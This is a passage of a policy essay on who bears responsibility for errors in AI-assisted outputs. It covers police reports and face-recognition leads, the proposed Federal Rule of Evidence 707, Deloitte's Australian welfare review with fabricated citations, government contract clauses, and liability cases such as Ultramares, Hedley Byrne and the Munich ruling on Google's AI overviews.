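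The harder problem is that a ban gives officers a reason to hide their use of AI. Under King County's policy, an officer who admits using AI has to write the report again, and can avoid that by keeping quiet. California's officers lose much less by disclosing it. A ban could also push officers from a secure product to public chatbots, whose privacy risks worried Clark even more.

Undisclosed use predated the memo. In August 2024 someone complained that a Seattle police sergeant was using ChatGPT and Grammarly to help write internal reports, and the sergeant acknowledged using AI, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). The police department had no AI policy. The city's police watchdog later concluded that the prosecutors' memo did not apply because the matter was not a criminal case, FOX 13 Seattle reported. Seattle police use this kind of internal report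 to record force, so someone injured by an officer might have had a strong interest in its accuracy.

### Fargo refuses other forces' searches

After the Lipps case, Fargo restricted where its police could request face recognition searches instead of banning them altogether. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), dated 25 March, allows members to send search requests only to approved intelligence centres, such as the state's own centre and the FBI. It bars them from using other police agencies or outside companies.

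Limiting the sources keeps most of the benefit of the technology, because detectives can still get leads. The department also needs to understand only a few sources, when it could hardly learn the methods of every neighbouring force. Detectives must record which agency ran the search and how many leads it produced. They should also submit every image of the suspect from an incident. Had they done so in 2025, the state centre would have received the surveillance photos.

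Under the policy, a search result is only a lead and cannot be the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the detective must review it with a supervisor, who helps ensure that independent evidence supports the match. Requiring independent evidence is the most valuable rule, because even an approved centre could match an innocent person who looks like the suspect.

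The policy's wording is weaker than its purpose, though. It does not define "independent", and its examples of further checks include reviewing someone's open social media accounts, alongside interviews, phone data and bank records. The detective in the Lipps case checked Lipps's social media too, so someone could repeat that mistake and still comply with the policy. Supervisors should insist on evidence that could prove the match wrong, such as a record of where the person was at the time of the crime.

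The policy may also not cover unrequested information. It controls where detectives send requests, but a neighbouring force's match could still reach them as an ordinary tip.

### Proposed Rule 707

Courts refuse evidence too, and American judges have debated whether they need a new rule to refuse AI output. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. An AI tool used by an expert has to meet that standard, but applying it is difficult when no expert testifies.

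Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The article's title suggests that the hearsay rule is the solution. The judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules think the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because it exists to protect cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

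The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability standard to machine output that a party offers without an expert, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explained in May. One of the committee's examples is a face recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

The proposal was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said unreliable AI evidence was already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted to wait, and many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

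The committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. A party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee did not recommend adopting this version, and its parent committee sent the subject back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission on the drafts, describes an October symposium on whether any rule is necessary. The rule is not in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

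Ontario's rules committee has been drafting provisions on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases, with the text due in November 2026, according to Wilbur (2026), *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

Rule 707 would have done little to help Lipps. Federal evidence rules don't bind state courts, and even in federal court they mostly don't apply when a judge decides on an arrest warrant or bail. Prosecutors also dropped her case before trial. The rule would rarely apply to an AI-drafted police report, because the report describes events instead of giving an expert opinion, and officers normally testify in person. An officer who rereads the report before testifying may repeat the software's mistake as a memory, and the jury will hear it as a first-hand account. A trial judge probably can't prevent that, but a prosecutor can by refusing the report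 at the start.

### What a refusal costs

When recipients refuse AI-drafted reports, police give up the time the drafts would have saved, which may be very little. The ACLU, summarising the independent research, cites a 2024 study that found no time savings from Draft One and another in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Anchorage police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because it had not saved time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025).

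Other tools may do better. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system whose users said it saved about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time. In a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, experts rated the terminology higher in those written with the system. Officers estimated the time savings themselves, and people often misjudge how long a task took. But if the figure is right, an officer who writes three reports in a shift would spend over an hour more on them under a policy like King County's.

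Refusing a lead does more harm than refusing a report, because the officer who was at the scene can rewrite a report but nobody can do the same for a face match. If Fargo turns away a neighbouring agency's correct match and the state centre finds nothing, a thief may go free. It therefore makes sense to be stricter with reports than with leads, provided that a lead only starts an investigation.

A recipient also must not refuse an AI output to avoid learning what it shows. If a face search points to someone other than the accused, the result may help the defence, and American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose such evidence. Prosecutors who decline to build a case on an AI output still can't discard it because it weakens their case.

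Refusal works best when the recipient is harmed by the source's mistakes. Prosecutors lose cases over bad reports, so King County's interest is close to the defendant's. A benefits agency that recovers money whenever it acts on a fraud flag has less reason to refuse flags, and the claimant has no right to make it refuse them. The recipient also needs bargaining power. Seattle's police have nowhere else to take a local felony case, but a small German bank that refused SCHUFA's scores would have to lend with less information than its competitors.

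## The case for control by contract: supplier scores and consultants' reports

Few organizations can refuse every report or rating that AI helped to produce. Supporters of control by contract think they don't need to, because a recipient that pays for an output can set conditions before it arrives. The recipient can investigate the seller first (due diligence) and require it to disclose any use of AI, keep records and allow audits. The terms can also vary with the purchase. A manufacturer buying a market study can require traceable sources, while a bank buying scores can ask how many past predictions came true.

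Contracts can also cover outputs that AI laws leave out, such as a private report that a consultancy writes with a chatbot. The client can require disclosure by adding one sentence to the order.

### How a supplier score works

Large companies buy from thousands of other firms and can't investigate each one, so they pay rating firms to do it. A rating firm collects company accounts, court records and news articles, and may send suppliers a questionnaire about matters such as emissions or working hours. A model sorts the text, for example by whether an article describes a fraud and which company it concerns. The rating firm converts the evidence into points and combines them into a score for financial risk or sustainability. The buyer then decides whether to keep the supplier, often by comparing the score with a minimum.

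Suppose a packaging maker gets 60 points for its filings, 70 for its questionnaire and 80 for its news coverage, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Its total is 68, and the buyer's minimum is 55. Then the model wrongly links the packaging maker to an article about the bribery trial of a company with the same name in another country. The news score falls to zero and the total to 52, so the buyer moves its orders to another supplier.

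The buyer's contract with the rater may let the buyer ask for the evidence behind the score, and anyone who read the article would spot the mistake. But the buyer has little reason to ask, because it loses little by switching suppliers. The packaging maker has a strong reason to ask but may have no contract with the rater. If it answered a questionnaire on the rater's website, it accepted terms that may include a way to dispute the result. But a rater that uses only public material needs no agreement from the firms it scores.

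The law gives the packaging maker little help. American consumer reporting law covers only individuals, and European data protection law mostly does too. Two other measures deal with errors in assessments of businesses, but neither would win back the lost customer. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, after accusing it of selling firms a product to improve their reports without giving them a reliable way to fix errors. A 2024 EU regulation requires firms that rate companies' environmental and social performance to notify a company before first issuing its rating, so that the company can point out factual mistakes.

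Raters also disagree with each other. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared sustainability ratings from six firms. The correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that nearly a third of the companies in one rater's lower half would be in another's upper half.

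Differences in the weights raters used explained only 6% of their disagreement. Their choice of topics explained 38%, and the remaining 56% came from measuring the same topics differently. These ratings mostly cover large companies and serve investors, so the figures do not measure the error rate of supplier scores. But small private suppliers publish less about themselves, so there is little reason to expect raters to agree more closely about them.

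A buyer can write "the scores must be accurate" into a contract, but it can hardly prove a breach when experts disagree on the right score. It would do better to require things it can check, such as the documents behind each score and confirmation that the documents concern the right company.

### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

A consultant's report contains more claims that a client can check, but the client still has to check them. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, for example by pausing their benefits.

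Deloitte proposed using AI to analyse the system's code. The department assessed the proposal and agreed to a tool based on ChatGPT that ran in the department's own cloud account. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and complete and format citations. Deloitte described this in a letter released by the Department of Finance, which manages the government's panel of approved consultancies, and said that its staff had reviewed AI output and corrected some errors but missed others.

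Emails released by the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, show that an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers on 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due. This check could not expose an invented book, because the book citations had no links. The report came out that month and found widespread problems with the framework, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*.

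Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the sources did not exist. On 22 August a journalist at the Australian Financial Review asked the department about two books supposedly by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, and an article that nobody could find. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from the judge in the Amato case, the 2019 court challenge to Robodebt. Deloitte had cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and had misspelled the judge's name.

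Deloitte assured the department on 22 August that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, but the invented quotation was in the body of the report. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that generative AI had caused errors and that its client had been told the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, replied six days later that "at no point was the department advised" of this, in a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, published in HRD, a trade magazine for personnel managers, reports that Deloitte withdrew the claim that its client had been told on 12 September.

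Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She argued that the payment had depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte refunded that sum, about 22% of the fee. Finance officials told a Senate hearing that they had learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

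The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations put a corrected version online on 3 October, just before a long weekend. It removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the Australian Financial Review's story. The new version named the approved tool for analysing code, but HRD reports that it did not name the tools Deloitte's staff had used for citations. The department's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described "a small number of corrections" and did not mention AI. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

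The chief executive of Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October, admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm maintained throughout that its findings were unaffected. Rudge doubted this. The new version often replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the claims had never rested on particular evidence.

Both could be partly right. Much of the review drew on interviews, internal documents and the system's code, which the false citations did not affect. But if Deloitte could change a reference without changing the sentence it supported, the sentence did not depend on the reference. A client reading the finished report cannot easily tell which sentences are based on real work.

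### The new Australian clause

On 17 March 2025, almost three months after Deloitte's contract began, the government published optional model clauses that require suppliers to get approval to use AI, check its output and keep records, as Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) explains. Suitable terms were available when the two sides amended the contract in June, but their later letters do not mention the clauses.

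After the case, the government also began requiring consultancies on the panel to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The Department of Finance told them its order forms would include new terms on AI.

The template for those orders, the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), gives agencies two options. Under the first, the supplier "must not use any AI Systems in the delivery of the Ordered Services". Under the second, the supplier may use agency-approved tools for listed purposes, but it has to check their output for accuracy and reliability. The table applies the second option to the welfare review.

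| What the clause requires | What happened in 2025 | Difference the clause would have made |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI only for approved purposes | The department approved code analysis, and staff also used AI for citations and a case summary | A clear breach, giving firmer grounds for a refund |
| Check AI outputs | Staff reviewed outputs but missed errors | Uncertain, since Deloitte could say that it had done the checks |
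| Keep records and provide them promptly on request | The department did not know that there was anything to ask about | Useful from 22 August, when the journalist called |
| Take full responsibility, with or without AI | Deloitte accepted responsibility and apologised | Little |

The clause would not have required Deloitte to admit what had happened. A supplier must notify the agency immediately if it discovers that someone used a banned system, such as DeepSeek's products, but it has no similar duty if staff use a permitted tool for a purpose the agency never approved. Deloitte's delay in August would probably not have breached the clause unless the department had asked for the records. Adding one sentence that extends the duty to notify to any unapproved use would close this gap.

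Other standard terms require suppliers to report "significant events", including matters that could damage the government's reputation. This duty is weak if the supplier decides when it applies. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it did not consider the errors or the press coverage to have a material adverse effect on the matters listed in the clause.

Agencies may hesitate to choose the ban, since the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) asks them to consider that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. The law firm Mallesons warns in *The DTA's Model AI Clauses* that approving every use separately can also cause delays. The firm adds that suppliers probably can't guarantee what an AI system produces, but can check the work they deliver. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), another law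 firm, objects that the model clauses overlook the buyer's part. If the buyer provides the data, the supplier may struggle to check the result.

Payment terms may matter more than any of this wording. The department recovered the last instalment because it could tie that payment to the quality of the final report. The department could have made a larger instalment depend on a spot check. Deloitte's report had about 140 footnotes. If 14 were false, an official who checked 20 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

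The government's sanctions have been milder than the publicity. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that officials told senators in December 2025 that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the panel. There are no reports of a suspension. The department's February briefing, *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), records no breaches of the supplier code in three reports to the Senate. Those reports cover only consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more, so the welfare review was too small to appear.

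### Disclosure rules in Britain and the United States

British guidance, first issued in 2024 and reissued in 2025 as Procurement Policy Note 017, gives public bodies sample questions for bidders, including whether they used AI to write the tender and whether AI is part of the service on offer. The questions are optional, and a truthful answer at the bidding stage would not have revealed a decision to use AI that staff made months later, as Deloitte's staff did.

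In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office leaves agencies to decide whether a contract should require vendors to disclose AI use. *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, would require vendors to protect government data and bar them from using it for their own marketing or business decisions. These protections do not cover the accuracy of the answers the government gets back.

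Buyers of AI systems can get much stronger contract terms than buyers of results. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's template for buying a system, *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, includes clauses on reporting incidents, explaining outputs, keeping logs and switching the system off. An extra right to audit the seller's AI records is optional. An agency that buys a report written with the same system gets only the shorter clause from the consultancy panel.

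### Later cases

Similar problems have arisen elsewhere since October 2025. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that Deloitte's Canadian firm cited several fake studies, with real researchers' names attached, in a report on nurse and doctor shortages for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The firm said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, the same sort of task that had gone wrong in Australia.

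Mayor Andrew Little of Wellington, New Zealand, said AI had written "large chunks" of a $435,000 Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. The report counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million, according to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026). People make such mistakes too, so AI may not have caused them. But Deloitte said in the fine print that the assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on the report to make decisions. As of September 2026, Deloitte had not offered a refund.

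A buyer who accepts that disclaimer pays for advice but agrees not to rely on it. A contract can therefore shift responsibility to the recipient as easily as to the source. Simon Colvin, a technology lawyer, argues in Pinsent Masons' *Organisations at risk of 'public controversies' if they fail in AI governance* that firms remain responsible for the accuracy of what they deliver to clients, even if they call it advisory. Whether courts would hold a firm responsible despite a signed disclaimer depends on liability law and on any caps or indemnities in the contract.

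Disclosure clauses also depend on the seller being honest. In August 2026, a US appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). A seller willing to falsify documents would also be willing to leave its use of AI undisclosed.

### What supervisors expect of banks

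Banks have had to deal with other companies' models for longer than most buyers have. Under American guidance from 2011, they were to manage the risks of bought models much like those of their own. They were to get evidence from the vendor about a model's design and testing, compare its predictions with what happened, and plan for losing access to it. The Bank of England's principles, in force since May 2024, also cover bought models.

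Comparing predictions with results is the most useful of these steps, because a bank can do it without seeing the model. If a bank lends to 1,000 people whose scores imply a 3% chance of default, it should expect about 30 defaults. If 60 people default, this is very unlikely to be chance, so either the score is too optimistic or the economy has changed. The bank can then demand an explanation or change supplier. It cannot test the scores of people it refused, because they never had a loan to repay. A good overall record also does not show that any one applicant's score is right.

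European rules on credit ratings, which mostly grade companies and governments, put duties on recipients more directly. Since 2013, banks, insurers and investment funds have had to assess credit risk themselves and may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on an outside rating. The duty falls on whoever uses the rating, even if they never see the model behind it. This is the closest equivalent in finance to the rule that American benefit agencies must verify a match before acting on it.

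General-purpose AI is harder to test this way because its answers are rarely simple predictions. According to *Control 3.8a*, a practitioner's guide to Microsoft's Copilot assistant in finance, a bank can't inspect the model's architecture or training data, so it has to limit how staff use the tool and monitor what it produces. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* warns that if a supplier uses AI both to do the work and to check it, the client can no longer treat the supplier's checks as an independent safeguard. A contract should therefore specify who or what does the checking.

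Supervisors can also examine some suppliers directly, which no single customer could force a supplier to accept. But in 2025 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the regulator of credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, lacked the authority to examine credit unions' technology providers.

### Who can negotiate, and who is left out

The Australian government has some of the strongest bargaining power of any buyer in its country, yet it recovered less than a quarter of what it paid for a report with invented sources. Smaller buyers usually accept the seller's standard terms. A large bank can insist on seeing a rating firm's test results, but a shop with 40 suppliers buys the same subscription on a website.

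Buyers may also overestimate how much they know about their suppliers' use of AI. In a survey reported in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, 92% of respondents were confident that they could see where third parties used AI, but only 67% said their organizations formally assessed the risks. AuditBoard, which ran the survey, sells software for managing such risks, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Still, a buyer who believes there is nothing to find is unlikely to use a right to audit.

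Subcontractors make it harder for the buyer to see how AI was used. An Australian agency can decide whether to allow subcontractors, and the main supplier remains responsible for AI that anyone in its supply chain uses. But if a freelancer hired by a consultancy drafts a chapter with a chatbot on a home computer, the consultancy may have no record to hand over. Mallesons expects suppliers to have trouble proving to an auditor that nobody in their supply chain used a banned system.

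Some recipients have no contract at all. In 2025 KPMG, another large consultancy, published a paper on the benefits of AI that turned out to be full of fabrications, according to *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* (Moon, 2026). A company that based an investment on that paper would have no fee to reclaim. Governments can be the source too. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI errors put governments in a difficult position.

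The jobseekers whose benefits the system could stop had the most at stake in the Deloitte review. They did not choose the consultant, could not see the contract and got no part of the refund. If the department had relied on a bad recommendation, the contract would have entitled the department, but not the jobseekers, to compensation.

The parties to a contract can choose to give outsiders rights. In England, a 1999 law lets a third party enforce a term if the contract says so or if the term is meant to benefit them, but companies routinely exclude that law from their contracts. A buyer of supplier scores could insist that the rater let every firm it scores see the evidence and correct mistakes. The rater would need staff to handle disputes and would pass on the cost, so the buyer would be paying to protect firms it can easily replace.

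## The case for ordinary liability law: who pays for the loss

A contract with a rating firm or consultancy usually doesn't cover the people hurt by the firm's errors, but liability law can apply without a contract. If an organization's carelessness causes someone else a loss, a court may order it to pay, whether or not it ran an AI system. Supporters of this approach argue that judges have long decided who is responsible for bad information, and that a wrong AI conclusion is another example of it.

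In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English contract, negligence and product liability law can already deal with harm from AI, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The taskforce is a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts. Its statement does not bind courts, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes, but the High Court adopted the taskforce's 2019 analysis of cryptocurrency within a month of its publication.

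One small Canadian case supports the taskforce's confidence. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812. The tribunal rejected the argument that he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page on the same website.

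### Who can sue over a careless statement

Courts are more cautious about imposing liability for careless words than for careless driving, because a wrong statement can spread to any number of people who each lose money by relying on it. The law of negligent misstatement lets people recover such losses but limits who can sue.

Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, set a narrow limit on liability in New York. The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Company had certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern, was worth $1,070,715 when it was insolvent. Ultramares relied on the certificate to lend Stern money, and lost it. The accountants had never heard of Ultramares, but they had supplied 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet and, as Quimbee's *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* explains, knew that Stern would show it to banks and creditors.

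Cardozo rejected the negligence claim but left Ultramares free to try to prove fraud. He feared that allowing negligence claims like this one could expose accountants, for a careless slip, to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he had let a buyer recover in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), where a seller of beans asked a public weigher to certify their weight for that buyer. The weigher got it wrong and the buyer overpaid. Cardozo allowed the claim because the certificate's purpose was to help that buyer.

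AI makes Cardozo's fear of liability to an indeterminate class more realistic, because one faulty model can produce millions of wrong statements. But a source that logs each output and its recipient can tell how many people could have relied on it directly, which makes the class much less indeterminate.

The English House of Lords took a broader approach in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client, Easipower, could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which replied that the company was good for its ordinary business. Easipower collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges said that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even with no contract between them. The agency still lost its case, because Heller had given its reply "without responsibility".

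Most American states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1977. Under that section, someone who carelessly supplies false information for others' business decisions is liable for losses caused by justifiable reliance on it. The supplier is liable only to a person or limited group that it intends to guide or that it knows will receive the information from its customer. The reliance must also occur in the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially similar one.

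### A valuation that changes hands twice

Suppose a warehouse owner hires a valuation firm and tells it that a particular bank needs the report for a loan. The firm's AI system confuses the warehouse with a larger building nearby, and nobody notices. The bank lends too much. It later sells the loan to an investment fund and gives the fund the valuation. The owner defaults, and the warehouse is worth far less than the debt.

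If the owner defaults before the sale, the bank bears the loss and sues. If he defaults afterwards, the fund does.

| Rule | Can the bank recover from the valuation firm? | Can the fund? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | Probably only if the firm dealt closely with the bank, as the weigher did with the bean buyer | No |
| Section 552 | Yes, because the firm knew who would use the report and for what | Only if the firm knew the bank would pass it to such buyers for a similar transaction |
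| English law since *Hedley Byrne* | Yes, unless an effective disclaimer applies | Only if the firm knew the report would reach a buyer like the fund, for that purpose |

The main attraction of this approach is that none of these answers depends on whether a person or a computer made the mistake. However, they do depend on what the source knew about where its output would go, so a source that never asks has an advantage over one that keeps careful records. A duty to log recipients would remove that advantage.

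The fund may have a better claim against the bank. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the taskforce thinks a company may be liable for a chatbot's misstatement if the company makes or adopts the statement. By the same reasoning, a bank that copies the valuation into its own sales document may have adopted the error, but a bank that forwards the original with the valuer's name on it has a better defence.

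Recipients also have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the output. The bank's position is strong if the firm signed the report as its own work, but weaker if the cover page says that an AI system wrote the report and nobody has checked it. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a leading English case on auditors, the House of Lords treated as important whether the speaker knew the listener was likely to act without independent inquiry. A rule that recipients must verify AI outputs could therefore weaken their claims against the source, which could say that it expected them to check.

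Courts do not always let a source avoid liability through a disclaimer. In 1977, after *Hedley Byrne*, the UK Parliament required many disclaimers of negligence to be reasonable. The House of Lords later refused to let a surveyor hired by a mortgage lender rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. A large company that accepts a consultancy's "please verify" notice should expect less sympathy from the courts, since it can read the terms and pay someone else to check.

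### The person who never relied on the output

The warehouse cases are easier than most cases involving second-hand outputs because the organization that relied on the report also lost the money. Negligent misstatement usually requires the claimant to have relied on the statement, so it offers little to people whose loss comes from someone else's reliance. A woman refused a mortgage because of a wrong score did not rely on the score herself, and the bank that did lost only a customer. Angela Lipps did not rely on the face match either.

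English courts have made some exceptions. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), an insurance company gave a former salesman a careless and damning reference, and another insurer would not take him on. The House of Lords held that the company owed him a duty of care even though he had not relied on the reference. That helps an employee whose former employer passes on a wrong AI rating. The reasoning applies less easily to a credit agency, because it may never have dealt with the people it scores.

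*Sebry v Companies House* (2015) comes closer. The UK's company registry received a winding-up order against Taylor & Son Ltd and recorded it against Taylor & Sons Ltd, an unrelated engineering firm. The registry corrected the entry within days, but credit agencies had already picked it up. Suppliers withdrew credit and the firm collapsed. The High Court held that the registry owed the firm a duty of care. The rating firm in the earlier example made almost the same mistake when it linked a packaging maker to another company's bribery trial, but it is a private firm with no official register to keep.

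Defamation law is another route, since it covers false statements made to others. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont builder had filed for bankruptcy, because a 17-year-old employee had attributed a former Greenmoss worker's bankruptcy to the company. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award. But courts often protect references and credit reports sent in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in them, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act bars most defamation claims by individuals over consumer reports unless the sender acted with malice.

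Other claims do not depend on reliance. Lipps is suing the city and detective that acted on the match, not the department that ran the search. People who suffer discrimination can sue under employment law, as the applicants in the Workday case are doing. In the EU, the GDPR entitles people to compensation if a breach of the regulation harms them and the organization cannot prove that it was in no way responsible. In March 2026 the CJEU held that refusing someone access to their data may be enough for a claim, even if the processing itself was lawful, as Oppenhoff reports. That matters to people who suspect that a second-hand output harmed them but cannot get access to it.

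### Google's AI overviews

The Munich ruling on Google's AI search summaries shows how a source can be held responsible to someone who never relied on its output. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a publishing house. The summary then included claims that the publisher was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and had links to a questionable company.

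LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) records that none of the web pages behind the summary made that link. The summary's first cited source, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers. Google said it had only displayed other people's information and so should have to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. The judges disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims that no website had made.

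Google also argued that users could follow the links and check. The court answered that a speaker is not usually excused just because further research could prove a statement false. Readers had no particular reason to check a complete and confident answer, and the feature would be far less useful if they had to check everything. The judges were also concerned that if Google were not responsible, nobody would be, because the publishers couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the false claims.

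The same reasoning would apply well to the packaging maker's rating, since no article had linked that company to the bribery trial. The buyer could have checked, but that should not excuse the rating firm.

The ruling has limits. The publishers obtained an injunction, which does not require proof of fault in German law, but a claim for lost sales normally does. They also found the error on a public search page, while a supplier may never see the score that lost it an order. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that Google plans to appeal and describes the case as one about "specific and narrow errors". *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual, so a higher court may disagree with it.

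### When acting on an output is careless

Most claims for damages require proof of carelessness, and an AI system can be wrong about someone even when nobody was careless. The benefits system described earlier flagged 585 people, 495 of them innocent. If the source disclosed those error rates, it may have done nothing wrong.

The recipient is much easier to criticise. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose checking a flagged person's payslips costs €40, and an innocent person who loses their benefits suffers €900 in late fees and other losses. Checking all 585 people would cost €23,400. Not checking would cost the 495 innocent people €445,500. On these figures, negligence law would impose roughly the same duty to verify that Congress imposed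 on American agencies in 1988, without a special statute.

But courts often decide that a public body owes no duty of care. In the 1980s the English Court of Appeal stopped a man from suing for negligence over a refusal of unemployment benefit, partly because he had been able to appeal the decision. An appeal may restore the benefit, but it will not usually compensate someone who lost their flat while waiting.

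Reed and colleagues also note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen it, and they cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable. This is less of a problem for scores and flags than for a chatbot that behaves in some new way. Anyone who knows a system's error rate can predict that it will flag about 5% of innocent people, even though nobody can predict which ones. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce is more protective of developers of general-purpose models, and thinks they will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream.

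In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

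The directive's withdrawal probably made little difference to most people harmed by second-hand outputs. According to its preamble, the directive did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then decided, because the victim could trace the harm to that human. The directive might have helped a loan applicant rejected by an online lender's computer, but it would not have helped one rejected by a mortgage officer who had read the same score, even though the fault might lie in a model the officer had never seen.

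### Software is a product, but information is not

The EU did agree on new rules for defective products, under which the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. But under its preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

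That distinction follows the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the printed newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was a service and the paper only carried it. She could still have a claim on other grounds, such as fault.

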